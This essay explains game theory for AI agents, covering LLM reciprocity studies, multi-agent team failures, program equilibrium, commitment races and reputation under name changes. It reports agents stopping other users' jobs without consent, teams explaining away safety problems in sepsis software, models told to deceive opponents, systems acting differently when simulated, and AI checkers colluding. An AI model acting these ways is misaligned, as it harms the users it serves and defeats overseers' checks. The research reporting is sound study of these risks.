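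The wording also makes it risky to describe all of a company's models as ruthless or kind. Zúñiga Bolívar cites Payne and Alloui-Cros as independent support for the view that Gemini is aggressive and OpenAI's models are cooperative. Yet with plain prompts and an equal start, only Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out, whose aggressive strategies were unusually willing to cooperate. Each company's model also wrote its own code, so a difference in programming skill could be mistaken for a difference in character. In an earlier study, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had models play a game in which players help strangers and earn a reputation. Claude was the most cooperative and OpenAI's model the least.

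Newer models don't clearly do better. Zúñiga Bolívar found Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost indistinguishable from Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the plain prompt. Willis and colleagues reported in 2026 that newer models made outcomes worse in simulated societies with hundreds of agents.

Across these studies, most models return cooperation and punish defection in some form when presented with the game. They vary much more in forgiveness, and only some adjust their play to the chance of meeting again.

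### From pairs to groups

People increasingly use agents that share a budget, a calendar or something else with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The models were from 2026 and included Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four agents had to get repairs into a shared program before a deadline, without enough capacity to test every repair. In the third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, where success meant seeing the urgent patient in time and finding a new slot for whoever lost theirs. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the third shows the percentage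 of successful cases. The agents in these teams could message one another.

| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Program repairs | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a particular request. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

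Because these are mixed-motive games, an observer using the theory of reciprocity might explain the failures by looking for agents that grab too much and others that retaliate. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models did stop or shrink other users' jobs without consent, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. But runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, perhaps because an agent was at least deciding which jobs should go first.

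The larger problem was that many agents did nothing. As the groups sharing the budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. An agent that leaves the budget alone is "nice" in Axelrod's sense, but a group of such agents can still waste most of it.

Other failures involved timing and information. In the assistant setting, the agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message arrived. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without this change. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better with only shared notes and the calendar than when they could also send messages.

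Most of the remedies resemble coordination devices more than punishments. Adding a leader that ranked jobs by value let the smaller teams beat the coordinator in the budget setting. In the repair setting, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the order of priority. Both results are close to Myerson's account of how a leader or a shared rule helps people settle on a better equilibrium. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success to 95 per cent.

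Groups can fail even when their members have no conflict of interest. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent, and then a team of one manager and eight programmers, to build software to select hospital patients for treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed treatment for 14 patients in 100. In the test data, 28 in 100 had sepsis, so the agents had to choose between staying within the budget and treating enough of the patients who had it.

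The teams chose to save money more often than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's general ability doesn't predict how it will behave in a team.

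Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part of the software, and agents in teams checked less often whether the whole system was safe. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one programmer the authority to fix any part of the system.

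Tit for tat doesn't apply to a case like this, because no agent gained by letting the others down and there was nobody to retaliate against. Axelrod's norms game is closer, since each player can leave it to somebody else to act for the group. But a player who holds back in that game avoids losing 2 points, while these agents seem to have held back because they were following their instructions. None of these studies tested the same models in both a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a group task, so nobody yet knows whether a model that reciprocates well in pairs is also a better teammate.

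## What changes when players are programs that can be read and copied?

The agents in these studies learned about one another only from moves and messages. Computer programs can also read each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that takes the other player's code as input and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of such a game, so neither player gains by submitting a different program.

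Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea back to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, Tennenholtz's program defects and that player gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even when the game is played only once.

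Defecting is still the better reply to any fixed move, but the other program's move depends on the code it reads. A player who submits a different program therefore also changes the other side's move. In Schelling's terms, each player has combined a threat with a promise, and neither had to go first.

The same device can support unfair outcomes. Suppose Row's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time and Column's always does, with each defecting if the other program isn't the one it expects. Row then averages 3.8 points and Column 1.8. Column has no reason to switch, because any other program would get at most 1. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. Under this theorem, players can reach any payoffs that their independent strategies allow, as long as each player gets at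 least what they could secure if the others tried to minimise that player's payoff.

### Why an exact match is not enough

Two copy-matching programs defect against each other if one programmer types an extra space or words the same rule differently, for example as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Programmers who can talk beforehand can agree on a text. Otherwise, each must guess what the other will write, just as the couple separated in the department store must each guess where the other will go, but with far more options.

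Early tournaments showed how hard it is to do better. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament, attempts to analyse opponents' code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalls a later tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

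### Cooperating on proof

A program can look for a proof of what the other program will do, so that its choice doesn't depend on exactly how the other's code is written. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied programs of this kind in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The simplest one cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, because a valid proof guarantees that the opponent will cooperate.

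When two copies of the program meet, they cooperate, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. Let P be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy". From the code, one can prove that if P has a proof, then P is true, because the program would find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

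Real programs can't search forever, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if each program searches only for proofs up to a certain length, provided that the limit is high enough. The outcome also depends on what the programs try to prove. If a program instead defects when it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, then by the same reasoning two copies of it defect.

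A program that cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent will cooperate also does so with unconditional cooperators, and so misses the payoff of 5 it would get by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues' "PrudentBot" cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects.

This method is hard to use outside small examples. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

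### Cooperating on a simulation

An easier way to find out what a program does is to run it. A program could run its opponent to see how the opponent treats it, then copy that move. But if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without running its opponent, so the chain of runs eventually ends. Otherwise, it runs the opponent as before and copies its move.

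Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Row's program has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating at once. If it doesn't, it runs Column's program, which has the same chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs Row's, and so on. The chance that the chain reaches n simulations is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 12 per cent for 20 simulations and 0.003 per cent for 100. The chain is therefore certain to end eventually. The last program in it cooperates outright and each earlier program copies that move, so both players cooperate.

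Oesterheld notes that the program resembles tit for tat. Its outright cooperation corresponds to tit for tat's move in the first round, and its copying corresponds to the moves in later rounds. The probability of running another simulation, 1 − ε, takes the place of w.

The limits on 1 − ε also turn out to be the limits on w. A constant defector gets 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4ε on average. This is no better than 3 if ε is at most 1/2. A program can't alternate between moves in a single round, but it can randomise. Suppose it cooperates with probability q. It receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so q is the same in both. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability x = ε + (1 − ε)q, and its opponent averages

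3qx + (1 − q)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

When the opponent always cooperates (q = 1), its expected payoff is 3, and the slope of that payoff in q is 1 − 3ε. If ε is above 1/3, the slope is negative, so the opponent gains by defecting occasionally. Deterring constant defection therefore requires 1 − ε to be at least 1/2, and deterring occasional defection requires at least 2/3. Tit for tat needs the same minimum values of w against constant defectors and alternators, respectively.

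| ε | Average number of simulations | Opponent's payoff from always defecting | Opponent's best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | Always cooperate (3) |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 | Always cooperate (3) |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 | Cooperate 5 times in 6 (3.02) |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 3.4 | Always defect (3.4) |

A small ε gives the best protection, but each program then needs about 1/ε simulations to reach an answer, even though the outcome is certain. If the temptation payoff were 4 instead of 5, ε could be as high as 2/3, the limit Oesterheld gives for his own example.

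Like tit for tat, the program cooperates with unconditional cooperators. In the interview, Oesterheld doubts that this is always a mistake. An opponent might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with those who cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. The second program would then defect against any player that exploits the first.

With three players, the number of simulations this method runs can grow exponentially. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and after ten generations there are more than 350. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that without a shared list, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's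 theorem.

These methods improve on exact matching partly because programs that use them can cooperate with one another. Oesterheld proved that his program cooperates with the proof-based ones, although PrudentBot needs a small change to allow for the random exit in Oesterheld's program. The copy-matching program doesn't cooperate with any of them.

### The race to commit

Players gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma when their programs can read each other, but in Chicken the ability to read the other program can be a weakness. Suppose that in the territorial dispute Row's program reads Column's and makes the best reply. Column can then submit a program that always mobilises, and Row's program backs down, so Column gets 5. If both players submit programs that always mobilise, both get 0.

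Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that powerful AI systems could fall into this trap. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and so don't care whether someone's past malice created their options. Such an agent gives in to a bully if giving in is now the better option. The agent and those it deals with therefore each gain by committing first. If they commit before they understand the situation or know what the others have done, the result can be disastrous. A note at the top of the paper describes its claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and the argument is still informal.

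Schelling described the same danger in his example of letters that cross in the post, where each side commits itself before learning that the other has done so. Code could make the danger worse, because a program may be able to commit itself faster than its opponent can check the commitment.

Row can respond to bullies by giving in only some of the time. If Row's program backs down with probability 0.6 when it meets a program that always mobilises, Column averages 3, no more than it would get by sharing. This removes the reason to bully only if Column knows about it before committing. If Column commits anyway, war breaks out four times in ten.

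Countries can also share the territory by submitting programs that make conditional commitments. If both submit "refrain if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise mobilise", each gets 3. If only one of them submits a different program, that country gets at most 1. But other pairs of programs support other divisions, and two countries that disagree about which division is fair can still end up at war.

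The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligent AI could avoid being influenced by its opponent by not simulating it until the AI had committed itself. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

### Making the collision harmless

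*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) instead describes a way to reduce the damage if bargaining fails, while leaving the bargaining itself unchanged. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each country appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert, and each can send either an army or just its leader.

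| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 with armies; 1, 1 without | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

When both countries demand the desert, they go to war if they have armies and quarrel harmlessly if they don't. The other three outcomes are the same with or without armies. But neither country dares to disarm alone, because a country with an army takes 5 from an unarmed one and leaves it with −5.

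In Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution, each country gives its representative an instruction that applies only if the other country gives the same one. The representatives must leave the armies at home but treat a quarrel as being as bad as war. The game then looks exactly the same to them as before, so they should play it the same way. Whenever they would have caused a war, they now cause a quarrel that does their countries no harm. In the equilibrium where each would have demanded the desert one time in four, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

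The pretence is necessary because, if the representatives knew that a quarrel was harmless, both would always demand the desert, and each country would get 1. A country that had expected its representative to win 2 would then reject the arrangement. With the pretence, neither country can end up worse off, however the representatives play. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such an arrangement a safe Pareto improvement, after the economists' term for a change that leaves nobody worse off. It works like Baumann's surrogate goal, but for both sides at once.

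The guarantee assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. People might not satisfy the second assumption, because they would find it hard to fear a harmless quarrel as much as a war. A program that maximises whatever score it receives should satisfy this assumption more easily.

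Such an improvement isn't always available. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes someone who must decide whether two people play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, but the method is supposed to make that irrelevant. There may also be several safe improvements that favour different sides, and choosing among them is another bargaining problem.

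In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) asked how much players can secure without agreeing on a particular improvement. In their model, programs whose demands clash can renegotiate. Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, every player prefers a program that can renegotiate, and each gets at least their lowest payoff in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the territorial game this is 1, the loser's payoff, which is more than the 0 from a war but well below an equal share. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more.

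### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, people had to write all of these programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could write them instead. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices, as Oesterheld's program does.

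They then had copies of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and a third group to deceive wherever it helped. After each ten-round match, each side could read the other's program and rewrite its own. The deceivers didn't do much better than their opponents. When successful types became more common in the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the coin-collecting game used to test LOLA, the copies told only to maximise their score won.

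This is only weak evidence for program equilibrium. The programs examined each other's code most in the first match and then relied increasingly on past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they mostly settled on variants of tit for tat, which doesn't require reading the other player's code. A single-round game would have been a stricter test.

Glass did test single decisions, using nine strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read two strategies at a time and decided whether the first would share a sum of money equally with the second or take it all. The "selfish" strategy, which always took everything, finished last because only the unconditionally generous strategy shared with it. The winner shared with any strategy that would share with it. When it met its own copy, its text allowed either both to share or both to take, and the model chose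 sharing without needing a proof or simulation.

The payoffs made this result likely. Glass assumed that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so receiving a share was worth about five times what it cost to give one. Opus also interpreted every strategy and carried out the resulting decision, so no player could depart from its written strategy. Real agents would have to trust whatever interprets and carries out a strategy, as well as the text itself.

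Language models can also use an opponent's code to write a response. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) gives a model the opponents' programs in its prompt and instructs it to write the best response. The same skill could help a model find a partner to cooperate with or a weakness to exploit.

### Can anyone read a neural network?

The theory assumes that each program sees the code that will actually run. This isn't true of most current AI systems, because companies usually keep their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, private. Publishing the weights wouldn't solve the problem, since nobody can yet tell from billions of numbers what a model is committed to do, as one can from the line "if identical, cooperate". Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a short program written by a model is much easier to inspect than the model itself. A company could therefore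 publish a small program that makes the final decision, but this would commit the company only if the model can't change or bypass the program.

Simulation needs less understanding, because a player only has to run the other side's system. But the system must not be able to tell a simulation from the real game. If it can, it will cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, earning 5 every time. A language model's behaviour also depends on its whole input, including its instructions, so the simulation has to reproduce that too.

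Secure hardware can certify that a machine is running a file with a particular fingerprint, a number calculated from the file's contents. The fingerprint doesn't reveal how the file will behave, but it lets a company confirm that it is dealing with the same model it tested last week, or with a copy of its own. This makes Tennenholtz's exact match practical for two customers of the same AI company. The match is still brittle, because any retraining changes the fingerprint. The certificate also doesn't stop the owner from switching the machine off or ignoring its decision.

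*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) mentions smart contracts, programs on a shared ledger such as Ethereum that can read one another's code, much as Tennenholtz imagined. A smart contract can give a program's owner a reason to keep a promise by holding a deposit and destroying it if the owner breaks the promise. This is a stronger commitment than the house buyer's bet, because there is no third party whom the seller can pay to call it off. But the contract can act only on facts that reach the ledger. It can check whether a payment arrived, but someone has to report whether an adviser was honest.

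Some commitments may not need to be verified in advance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the other side can verify only afterwards.

Programs may also be able to cooperate with only partial information about each other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give each program only a set of probabilities about which program it faces. This could represent what one learns by questioning a model without seeing its weights, or by knowing which company made it. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulated evolution.

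Duclaux and colleagues warn that AI systems meant to check one another could use the same information to collude. They note reports that some agents in the attack on Hugging Face ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which seemed to be against their individual interests. A designer who wants honest checking may therefore have to limit what the systems can learn about each other. Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. Oesterheld observes that trading firms don't reveal their algorithms because, in trading, one firm's gain is mostly another's loss.

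### Partners who can change their names

Retaliating against an AI agent can be harder than retaliating against an army in the opposite trench, because an agent that has cheated can return a second later under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, who analysed this problem for online communities in 2001, found that cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment at first, and that no other equilibrium does much better if changing names is free.

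Suppose that everyone can see how each name has behaved, that players meet strangers, and that w, here the chance of playing another round with anyone, is 0.9. If players trust every new name, an agent that defects and changes its name after each round expects 50 points, while an honest one expects 30. Now suppose that established players defect against a new name once, then cooperate with it if it cooperated. The cheat gets 5 for defecting, 0 in the next round for cooperating under a new name, then 5 again, and so on, for an expected total of 26.3. Honest agents now do better than the cheat, but an honest newcomer gets 0 in its first round and so expects only 27.

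These are the alternator's payoffs against tit for tat, so one round of dues is enough only if w is at least 2/3. An entry fee could replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick warn that it would keep out people who expect to gain little from joining.

Copying weakens these defences. An owner can run a thousand agents and have them pay their dues to one another. When an established agent exploits a new one with the same owner, the owner collects the 5 points that the newcomer appears to sacrifice. The agents can also praise one another's honesty. To prevent this, a community would have to count only dealings between agents with different owners, or charge a fee that goes to someone other than the owner.

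It is also unclear whom to punish. If a shopping agent cheats, the victim could retaliate against that account, its owner, or every agent built on the same model. The owner loses nothing by abandoning the account. Punishing the model would harm thousands of customers who did nothing wrong. But if the model itself tends to cheat, its record with one customer is a useful warning to the rest. A new version may behave differently under the same name, so a good record can suddenly become out of date.

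Friedman and Resnick suggested giving each person one free name per community, which they couldn't replace, and using encryption to keep their identity private. For AI agents, the name would have to belong to the owner and cover all of the owner's agents, including copies. A cheat could still make new agents, but they would inherit the record attached to that name.
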